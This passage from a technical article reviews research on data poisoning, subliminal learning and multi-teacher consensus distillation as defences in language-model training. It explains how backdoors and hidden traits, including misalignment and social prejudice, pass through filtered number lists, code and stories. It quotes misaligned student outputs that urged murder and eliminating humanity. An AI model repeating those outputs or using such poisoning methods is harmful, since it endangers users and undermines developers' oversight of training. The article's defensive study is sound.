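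The last measure is to cap the number of examples that one source can contribute. If a developer has each of four teachers write ten examples from every page, one page yields 40 examples and seven pages yield 280. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although those documents were not question-and-answer pairs, so the number is only a rough guide. With a limit of five examples per website, counted across all the teachers, an attacker would need 50 websites to supply 250 examples. In rapid response, the limit would apply to each person who submits jailbreaks.

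A cap on each source works even when every other check has failed, because it doesn't require recognising the injection. But developers need to know who is behind each source. One person can run 50 websites or open 50 accounts, and many unrelated sites carry comments and reviews that anyone can write. A strict cap also discards good material from large, legitimate sites, so developers will be tempted to exempt the best-known ones, including those where strangers can post.

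## How harmless-looking outputs carry hidden traits

A developer can remove every injected instruction and every visibly bad answer from a teacher's outputs and still pass the teacher's faults on to the student. This can happen through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from outputs that neither mention nor visibly show it.

### Owls in the numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 that never received the instruction about owls.

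Students trained in this way named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. This comparison is necessary because fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences even when the teacher has none, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found. The trait also passed to students when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

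The same team trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher, meaning one with harmful aims or attitudes, after removing numbers with negative associations. The student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that it proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and that it told a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him. These examples show that misalignment can pass through numbers, but not how often such a student gives harmful answers.

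Traits transferred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1, and even then transfer was unreliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, Cloud and colleagues could pass on preferences for only four animals, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any prompts, cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

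Call the shared starting weights θ₀, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires some of the trait by taking a small step down the slope of L:

Δ(teacher) = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about J Δ(teacher). A student that takes a small step to close that gap, with squared error as its loss, changes its weights by

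Δ(student) = η Jᵀ J Δ(teacher)

Here ε and η are the sizes of the two steps. The resulting change in the student's loss on the trait is approximately

∇L(θ₀) · Δ(student) = −(η / ε) · |J Δ(teacher)|²

The right-hand side is always zero or negative. The prompts enter only through J, so they can be about numbers, gardening or anything else.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both starting at 0. Raising the first weight strengthens the model's preference for owls, and its answer to a number prompt is the first weight plus twice the second. A teacher whose first weight is raised to 0.1 answers 0.1 instead of 0. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match that answer. Raising either weight would bring its answer closer, and a small training step raises both, for example by 0.01 and 0.02. Training on the teacher's number therefore slightly strengthens the student's preference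 for owls. In a differently built model, the answer might be twice the second weight minus the first. A training step towards the same teacher's answer would then lower the first weight and weaken that student's preference for owls.

The guarantee covers only a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from different weights and may no longer favour the trait. The guarantee also requires the teacher to stay close to the starting point. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of that change the student recovers.

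The theorem also allows for no effect. If the teacher's change does not alter its outputs on the chosen prompts, J Δ(teacher) is zero and the student learns nothing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that the effect weakens when the student learns from too few outputs to reflect the teacher's change.

The theorem has two other limits that matter for distillation. It does not apply to models with different starting weights, so it neither predicts nor rules out transfer between them. It also describes a teacher whose weights have changed, so it does not by itself explain the experiment with the owl-loving GPT-4.1, which had the same weights as its student but a different instruction.

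### Where the signal might lie

An early proposal was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of certain numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found the trait still passed to the student when they trained only on tokens without such links. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when training skipped those positions.

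However, the signal may not always depend on position. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random according to how often the biased teacher used it, regardless of the prompt and the rest of the list. These scrambled lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the larger OLMo-1B models. Earlier shuffling experiments on instruction-tuned models had also destroyed most of the effect. How much the transfer depends on simple frequencies rather than finer structure evidently varies from model to model.

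Divergence tokens locate the signal without explaining how a few digits come to alter a preference for animals. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They compared the teacher's activations with and without its instruction to love an animal, and the student's activations before and after training:

v(teacher) = average of [activations with the trait instruction − activations with a neutral one]

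v(student) = average of [activations after fine-tuning − activations before]

The teacher's and student's vectors are both steering vectors, so adding either one to a model's activations shifts the model's behaviour in a particular way. During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

When the researchers then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the trained student's change along the student's own vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. They also tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference tended to transfer if adding the vector directly could produce it. In Qwen, preferences for four animals for which the vector had no effect did not transfer at all.

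Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has two kinds of effect. A filter removes the effects related to the vector's meaning, such as mentions of owls, from the data. It leaves side effects peculiar to one model, such as small changes in the numbers that model chooses. A student with the same internals as the teacher can learn the vector from these side effects, but a different model can't. Removing the vector left part of the trait in place, so the researchers don't claim that one vector explains everything.

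### A signal in the data themselves

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It assumes that language models are approximately log-linear. If s is an instruction such as "you love owls", p a prompt and r a response, then

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

The vector ψ(s) represents the instruction s, and φ represents the prompt and response. An instruction to love owls makes some answers to unrelated questions very slightly more likely. Training on thousands of such answers moves the model towards ψ(s), much as if someone had given it the instruction, even if the bias in each answer is too small to notice.

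The account predicts that a biased teacher isn't even necessary, and the researchers tested this by selecting examples from existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They scored each pair by how much the instruction would increase a model's preference for the better answer:

w = [log P(better | p, s) − log P(worse | p, s)] − [log P(better | p) − log P(worse | p)]

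Training on the highest-scoring pairs gave students the trait, although nobody had written the answers with that trait in mind. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect also appeared in students built on other models. This fits the assumption that φ is roughly the same across model families, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that only model-specific side effects carry the signal. Both accounts could be right about different data, since answers in ordinary language have meanings that every model represents, while arbitrary numbers have few.

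According to lecture notes from MIT, log-linearity also implies that subliminal data amplify tendencies a model already has instead of adding new information. If so, a teacher should pass on a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is much cheaper than adjusting all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains a small correction:

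W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

In LoRA, the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction to the weights can use, and α sets the correction's strength. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and they concluded that it was a fragile artefact of LoRA.

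Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak in transfer came from using the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate, and once the researchers tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student.

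Full fine-tuning did pass on the trait when the researchers used 500,000 different lists. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although it greatly reduces the amount of data required. (Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical project would see.)

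The same results refute Blank and colleagues' finding that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight. Feng's team and Tang's team both obtained transfer with plain gradient descent, though Feng's team did so only with enough different examples.

Nief and colleagues' findings about context have held up better. They trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under that prompt but 12.9 per cent under an empty one. When they trained with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, a rank-8 student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under the ChatGPT prompt and 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default. A tester who used only Qwen's default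 prompt would have missed the second student's trait.

### Why the amount of data matters

Repeating a small dataset is a poor substitute for new examples. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes on the same 10,000 lists, and at higher ranks the resulting preference for cats was weaker than after two passes on 25,800 different lists. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng suggested that repetition doesn't add new divergence tokens, as new lists do.

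Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They gave a teacher a known steering vector Δ and had a student learn a vector of its own, with every other part of the model frozen. The student's first steps were approximately

step from probabilities = F Δ

step from text = F Δ − sampling noise

The matrix F measures how strongly a change in each direction affects which numbers the model chooses. It distorts the teacher's vector by enlarging some parts and shrinking others. Further training gradually corrects this by building up the shrunken parts, but in text distillation it also builds up the noise in them. Reducing that noise requires new examples rather than more passes over old ones.

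Students that learned from probabilities needed only a few hundred lists to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly, while students that learned from text fell well short even with tens of thousands. The third section showed that the two kinds of training push a student in the same direction on average, but this experiment shows that training on text needs far more examples to approach that average. Tang and colleagues found a similar result in on-policy distillation, where a few hundred different texts, each used several times, gave about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 did.

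Developers can't assume that keeping a student close to its base model will stop hidden traits from transferring. Feng and colleagues found that penalizing large weight changes often strengthened the hidden bias, perhaps because a broad preference is simpler to learn than thousands of separate number choices. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning*, however, reports that the bias weakened under a penalty that kept the student's predictions close to the base model's and was strongest early in training. The penalties differed in both type and timing, and nobody has yet explained which difference accounts for the conflicting results.

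### What the explanations predict

The predictions below about full fine-tuning come directly from the accounts or follow closely from them. The predictions about using several teachers are inferences that nobody has properly tested.

| Explanation | Under full fine-tuning | With several teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence tokens | The trait passes if there are enough different tokens of this kind | Clean teachers with the same base model write the usual numbers at those positions and weaken the signal |
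| One direction in the activations | Transfer is weak or absent | The student learns roughly the average of the teachers' directions, weighted by their share of the data |
| Log-linearity | The trait can pass, because the signal is in the data | Weak biases that teachers share add up, and opposite ones cancel |
| LoRA artefact | No transfer | No clear prediction |

The results with 500,000 lists contradict the last account and require a change to the second. Blank and colleagues found that students still learn steering vectors under full fine-tuning, but less reliably, so their account needs to allow for more data to compensate. Divergence tokens fit the results but don't explain why low ranks need so few examples. Log-linearity also fits, but it is broad enough to fit almost any training method.

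In the running example, suppose that only D has a hidden trait and that the student shares D's base model. If A, B and C are clean versions of that base model, the student should move roughly a quarter as far in D's direction as it would with D as its only teacher. If they have other base models, their answers may mostly add noise rather than counteract the trait. If all four teachers instead descend from a model that already had the trait, adding teachers gives no protection against it. Keeping only the outputs on which unrelated teachers agree might protect against it, and the next section examines that remedy.

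### How different the base models must be

Tang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of related and unrelated models. They paired Pythia teachers and students that shared their starting weights, the order of their training data, both or neither, and used numbers to pass preferences for animals from teacher to student. For each pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student was. The gains in the table are the percentage-point increases in that probability among the students they counted.

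| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

Every pairing showed more transfer than chance could explain, so the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting point. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which treats the teacher as a kind of random network and concludes that the student must share its starting weights. But transfer between different models was usually slight, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed very long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

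More worryingly, on-policy distillation passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the student learned more from a different model than from a teacher made from its own base. The students saw no text about bears, but they did see the teacher's probabilities, which placed bear-related words among the ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model's did. In a version of the training that used only the most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer and almost eliminated it from the 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one. The signal was therefore less hidden than in the number lists, but a developer who read only the text would still have missed it.

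### Prejudice in harmless stories

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used stories and computer code to pass on social prejudice. This is a more realistic danger than passing on a favourite animal through random numbers, because that preference is harmless and few developers train on random numbers.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of dangerous advice about extreme sports, which made it more likely to write harmful material in general. They then gave this misaligned teacher a bias prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that men are naturally better leaders, and had it write stories or code. A keyword filter removed answers that mentioned the group in question, and an LLM judge removed answers that referred to it indirectly. The researchers trained students from three model families on the remaining answers, with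 at most 3,700 examples for stories.

The researchers measured prejudice with questions that lack the information needed for an answer, such as who is likelier to have planted a bomb. The right answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias = tendency to choose the stereotyped answer × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Training on stories raised the bias score by an average of 25.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 in Mistral-7B and 16.4 in OLMo-2-7B. The largest rise was 46.3 points, for a stereotype about Muslims in Llama. Training on code raised the score by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. These figures use the point in training when each bias was highest, so they overstate what a developer would find at an arbitrary stopping point. Cho and colleagues report almost no drop in performance on three ordinary tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding.

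The controls show what the bias prompt and the teacher's misalignment each contribute. The table gives the change in Llama's bias score, averaged over four stereotypes, after training on stories.

| Teacher | No bias prompt | Bias prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.9 | −3.4 |
| Misaligned | +4.7 | +21.6 |

The large rise in the student's prejudice required both a misaligned teacher and the bias prompt, since the same prompt slightly reduced prejudice when an ordinary teacher wrote the stories. The prompt determined which group the student became prejudiced against, and the misalignment seems to have made the teacher follow the prompt. Cho and colleagues attribute about 78 per cent of the effect to the prompt, because 4.7 of the 21.6 points appeared without it, but this split is too simple because the prompt's effect depended on the teacher.

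The teacher's model family made a large difference. Mistral's score rose by 19.3 points when a misaligned Mistral wrote the data and by 6.6 when a misaligned Llama did. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. The average conceals some exceptions, since the score for the stereotype about Muslims reportedly still rose by 23.17 points when Mistral learned from Llama's data. (The paper gives exactly the same figure for a much larger Qwen student, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

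Several results fit the log-linearity account. In free-form answers, common stereotypes raised the share of biased responses by 26 to 62 percentage points, while flattering opposites raised it by less than 5. We would expect this difference if training mostly amplified associations the student already had. Math problems, which leave a teacher little freedom in how to answer, produced no meaningful bias.

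The researchers also used the same theory to build a screening test that checks whether a suspected stereotype makes the whole dataset more probable than neutral sentences of the same form do. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but it works only if the developer suspects the right stereotype.

Stories can contain clues that numbers can't, such as which characters take charge, and an LLM judge might miss them. Some of the prejudice may have passed through subtle meaning in the stories rather than through model-specific patterns. The distinction matters because subtle meaning can also affect a student unrelated to the teacher, as with Phantom Transfer, discussed in the section on filtering.

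### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The advice about extreme sports is an example of a related route, called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned on subjects that had nothing to do with programming. The training examples in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, unlike the number lists.

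A teacher that often writes vulnerable code could therefore do more harm than a developer would expect from counting the vulnerable programs. The risk from an ordinary coding teacher is probably smaller than in these experiments, which concentrated on bad examples, because most of its programs would be sound. A developer should still test a coding student's behaviour outside coding, and should treat a security scanner as protection for that behaviour as well as the code.

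### Choosing a teacher with a different base model

For text distillation, a teacher with a different base model from the student's is the safer choice if the candidates are otherwise equal. The difference makes the transfer of a hidden trait weaker and less likely, and choosing such a teacher is easy to do when several good ones are available. It does not reduce bias that a reader could see in the outputs, and it gives less protection when the outputs are stories or conversation than when they are numbers.

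Choosing a teacher from a different model family is harder in probability distillation, because the teacher and student need a shared vocabulary and models in the same family usually have one. It is also less useful, because probabilities can transmit a trait with far fewer examples than text does, and in on-policy distillation a different base model did not reliably protect the student. A developer who can't vouch for the teacher gains more by training only on its text than by switching to a teacher from another family.

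A teacher that shares the student's base model is dangerous only if it has a harmful trait to pass on. But a developer may not know that the models are related. Many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a few popular ones, sometimes under unrelated names, and the maker of a closed model doesn't have to disclose what model it started from. A published dataset may not name the model that wrote it. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden goal, publish useful training data that the model wrote, and affect anyone who fine-tunes the same base model on those data. Popular base models are the obvious targets, since one dataset could affect many students.

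It is unclear how much harm such an attacker could do without visible clues. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, number lists passed on essentially no backdoor through text, but the experiments used far fewer lists than most demonstrations of subliminal learning. Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Beyond owls* (October 2026) that learned skills and backdoors can also pass subliminally. Until someone establishes how much data this takes, a developer who must use a related teacher should keep its share of the training set small and count all models descended from the same base as one source.

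## Combining teachers, and why agreement is only partial protection

If only one of four teachers has a hidden trait or planted behaviour, the fault should be missing from whatever all four have in common. Developers can use this in several ways, which differ greatly in how much one bad teacher can still pass on.

### The main ways to combine teachers

The simplest way to combine teachers is to pool their answers into one training set. Pooling dilutes bad answers but doesn't remove them, so if teacher D supplies 500, all 500 still reach the student.

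A developer can instead send all four teachers the same prompts and keep the answer that most of them give. Voting on whole answers this way works well when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter.

The other rules need the teachers' probabilities. All four teachers receive the same prompt and unfinished answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each rule combines the four probabilities for a token into one score, rescales the scores to add up to 1, and uses them to pick the next token. The score may be the mean, the median or the minimum. A quorum of q uses the q-th largest probability, so a token scores highly only if at least q teachers give it a high probability.

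Suppose an honest teacher gives a token, such as the first word of an advert, a probability of 0.02, while a compromised teacher gives it 0.42. For simplicity, all other tokens count as one alternative, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.58 respectively. The table gives the token's final probability when one, two or three of the four teachers are compromised.

| Rule | Score before rescaling | One compromised | Two compromised | Three compromised |
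|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Sum of the four probabilities, divided by four | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Geometric mean | Fourth root of their product | 0.047 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Median | Average of the middle two | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | Smallest | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quorum of two | Second largest | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Quorum of three | Third largest | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.42 |

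Taking the minimum gives more than 0.02 because the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The smallest probability for the token is 0.02, from an honest teacher, and the smallest for the alternative is 0.58, from the compromised teacher, so the token's rescaled probability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.58), or about 0.033.

A quorum works well while fewer than q teachers raise the token's probability. Once q of them do, it can be worse than averaging. With two compromised teachers, a quorum of two gives the token a probability of 0.30, while the arithmetic mean gives it 0.22. The threshold q therefore has to exceed the number of teachers that share a fault, and the developer doesn't know that number.

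The minimum looks like the safest rule in the table only because the compromised teacher, D, doesn't give the token an extreme probability. If D gives the token 0.999 and everything else 0.001, the minimums are 0.02 for the token and 0.001 for everything else, which rescale to a probability of 0.95 for the token. This happens because a rule that requires every teacher's support lets any one teacher suppress the honest alternatives. A quorum of two or three would still give the token 0.02.

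### Why penalties only average the teachers

A developer might prefer to train one student on the teachers' pooled answers and penalise it for deviating from any of them. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proves that such penalties amount only to averaging the teachers.

The type of average depends on how the penalty measures the difference between student and teacher. If it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as probability distillation does, the total penalty is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the arithmetic mean of the teachers'. If it uses the on-policy version, with student and teacher exchanged, the best student matches the rescaled geometric mean. For two teachers, T₁ and T₂, let G be that geometric mean and Z the sum used to rescale it. Then

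KL(S, T₁) + KL(S, T₂) = 2 · KL(S, G) − 2 · log Z

Z does not depend on the student S, and KL(S, G) reaches zero only when S equals G.

Suppose the base model gives a token probability p, and one teacher raises it to (1 + δ)p while the other leaves it alone. The arithmetic mean is (1 + δ/2)p, and the rescaled geometric mean is at least √(1 + δ) · p. If the first teacher doubles the token's probability, the student keeps half of the increase under the arithmetic mean and at least 41 per cent of it under the geometric mean.

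The proof covers only the penalty. The pooled answers may pull the student in either direction, and they are another way for poison to reach it. Making the penalty heavier doesn't help, because it only keeps the student closer to the average.

### Training on what separate sources have in common

Narang and colleagues propose a different procedure, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, for a developer who has datasets from several suppliers and can't tell which are clean. An attacker may corrupt every example in a dataset and may know the task and the base model.

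The method assumes that the developer knows which examples came from which source, and that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any single unwanted one.

The developer first creates the teachers by fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The teachers then jointly generate a new answer to every prompt in the datasets, using one of the combination rules to choose each token. Finally, the developer discards the original answers and trains a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new ones. The student inherits none of the teachers' weights and takes no more compute to run than one teacher.

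A developer who buys answers from A, B, C and D could treat each company's answers as a separate dataset. This would need only text from the outside models, because the developer's own copies would supply the probabilities. The experiments did not test this arrangement.

The researchers also tried a base-relative minimum, which compares each teacher's probability for a token with the base model's. If the teachers all raised the probability, or all lowered it, the rule accepts the smallest change. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. If the base model in the worked example gives the token 0.02 and the honest teachers haven't changed that, the result is 0.02 even when D gives 0.999. However, this rule requires the developer to trust the base model.

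In the first experiment, two datasets taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". The student trained on answers chosen by the minimum rule ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening.

The second experiment replaced the visible openings with subliminal learning. Alongside the joke examples, each teacher trained on number lists from a model that secretly preferred pandas or eagles. The student, which used the base-relative rule, kept the joke in 86 per cent of answers. When asked about favourite animals, it named pandas in 5.2 per cent of answers, compared with 4.6 per cent for the base model, and eagles in 19.6 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent. This result is encouraging because the teachers and student shared a base model, which normally makes such traits easy to pass on, but it covers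 only two animals and one student.

The researchers also applied the rules to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Kimi K2.6, which they could reach only through an online service. They gave copies of each model different animal preferences in the system prompt. The base-relative rule cut the excess preference from 64–75 per cent to 2.3 per cent in the GPT model, and from 34–41 per cent to 1.5 per cent in Kimi. Applying the rules requires a service that returns token probabilities and lets the model continue text it did not write. The GPT service returned only the five most likely tokens, and Kimi's returned at most 20. The minimum rule often produced no answer because the teachers' lists had no token in common.

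### What happens when several teachers share the harm

The most realistic experiment used four teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and one to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The others learned to give good advice on the same medical questions. The table shows the number of bad answers out of 80.

| Method | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
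|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the pooled data | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Averaging the teachers' weight changes | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Quorum of three | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Minimum | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student trained on the base-relative answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On their own, the bad teachers gave between 39 and 46 bad answers, the good teachers gave between two and five, and the base model gave one. Every method in the table classified 85 to 88 per cent of the voice requests correctly, compared with 66 per cent for the base model, so they all preserved the useful skill.

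The quorum of three protected very well against one bad teacher, but with three bad teachers it gave no protection and did slightly worse than pooling. It also let through 13 bad answers when only two teachers were bad, even though two are too few to form a quorum. Similarly, in the worked example, rescaling raises the token's probability from 0.02 to 0.033 when two teachers are bad. With one bad teacher, the minimum did worse than the quorum, as expected from the arithmetic. But the 80 answers came from only 16 prompts, and the 95 per cent interval for the minimum's eight bad answers runs from 2 to 16.

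The base-relative rule still worked when three of the four teachers were bad, because a single good one was usually enough to restore the base model's behaviour, and the base model gave sound medical advice. The rule would not protect against a fault that the base model already had or that all four teachers had learned.

Distillation did not always preserve the protection. In a separate experiment, five of six teachers had learned bad medical advice, and all six had learned to end their answers with a joke. The base-relative rule itself produced 5 bad answers out of 320, but the student trained on its output produced 12, and the number of jokes fell from 251 to 203. Narang and colleagues caution that other differences between the two runs may explain part of the gap.

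### Useful behaviour that strict agreement discards

Strict rules can also remove what the developer wants. When the researchers deleted the jokes from one of four datasets, a unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A quorum of three produced 104, and its student 115, with none of the unwanted openings. Ideally, then, the threshold satisfies

most sources that share any one fault < q ≤ number of sources that teach the useful behaviour

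The developer can estimate the right-hand side from what each supplier agreed to provide, but can only guess at the left.

Different wording causes a similar loss. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 jokes in 128 answers, because the teachers never supported the same token. Narang and colleagues recovered 111 with semantic smoothing. Each teacher drafts a few short continuations, and a separate model measures how similar they are in meaning. If two teachers' drafts are similar enough, each teacher adds support to the other's first word. This test was much easier than matching two differently worded explanations would be, because the software reduced each draft to its opening label before comparing them.

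The loss is greater when teachers have different strengths, which is a common reason for using several of them. If only D is good at an obscure programming language, only one teacher in four supports its skill, the same as for a fault that only D has. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, accept this loss as inherent, because a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one.

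### Why teachers make the same mistakes

Agreement is most informative when teachers are independent, and teachers from different companies are less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

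Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed, so a developer who picks the four strongest teachers may get four that make similar mistakes. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

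Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. At the same correlation, four teachers would be worth about 1.8, and no number of them could exceed 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9 per cent of such cases. Cleverer ways of counting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

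These figures describe unintentional errors on questions with fixed answers. A backdoor planted in D alone would not correlate with anything in A, B or C, so the danger comes from faults with a common origin.

One such origin is the web. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar feedback training and similar architectures as causes. A false claim on a popular page could reach all three models during training, just as a shared seed page can reach all four teachers.

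Teachers can also agree because they share an ancestor. If the American agencies' advisory of September 2026 is right, MiniMax's M2 and StepFun's Step 4 both learned from Claude models, so a developer who used both as teachers might mistake traits they inherited from Claude for independent agreement. The duplication can also be deliberate. One person could publish three models or datasets under different names, and a reseller could answer requests for two models with the same one. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) assumes an attacker who similarly controls many of the participants in a shared training project. In the medical experiment, the bad teachers all learned from the same dataset and differed only in their random seeds, much as they would if one supplier had posed as three.

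Developers can group teachers known to share an origin and give each group one vote. They can also check for unknown shared origins by asking every teacher difficult questions with known answers and comparing their wrong answers. If two teachers make many of the same mistakes, that is a reason to put them in the same group. Having few mistakes in common is weaker evidence that they are independent, because an attacker who runs several models can make them behave differently on everything except the planted behaviour.

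Vote counting can't help once a majority of the models share a fault. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for any rule that uses only the final answers and treats all models and all answers alike. Suppose three of five models answer "4" and two answer "7". The count is the same whether the three are honest and the two corrupt, or the reverse, so a rule that picks "4" when the three are honest must also pick it when they are corrupt.

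The paper's alternative is to have the models take turns extending one unfinished answer, so that an honest minority can correct it before it is complete. This works if the honest turns do more good than the corrupt turns do harm. It substantially improved accuracy on mathematics and logic questions when most of the models had instructions to favour the same wrong answer. Another model can point out a mistake in that kind of reasoning, but an advert or a slight preference contains no faulty step to correct. Taking turns would also let a corrupt teacher write part of every answer.

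### Why long answers rarely match

Voting on whole answers also works only if different teachers can produce the same answer. Two teachers may explain photosynthesis equally well without sharing a sentence. If they have a 90 per cent chance of choosing the same token at each step, the chance that they write an identical 50-token answer is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

A developer might instead compare answers by general similarity. Earlier research found that different models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remained after allowing for that. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two teachers agree on the part that matters. For example, two summaries of the same product review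 will look alike even if one ends with an advert.

Consensus sampling, the method that Kalai and colleagues propose, avoids the need for identical answers by asking how likely each teacher would have been to write a given answer. The developer supposes that at least s of the k teachers are safe, without knowing which. The method picks a teacher at random, has it write an answer, and gets every teacher's probability for that complete answer. It accepts the answer with probability

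average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

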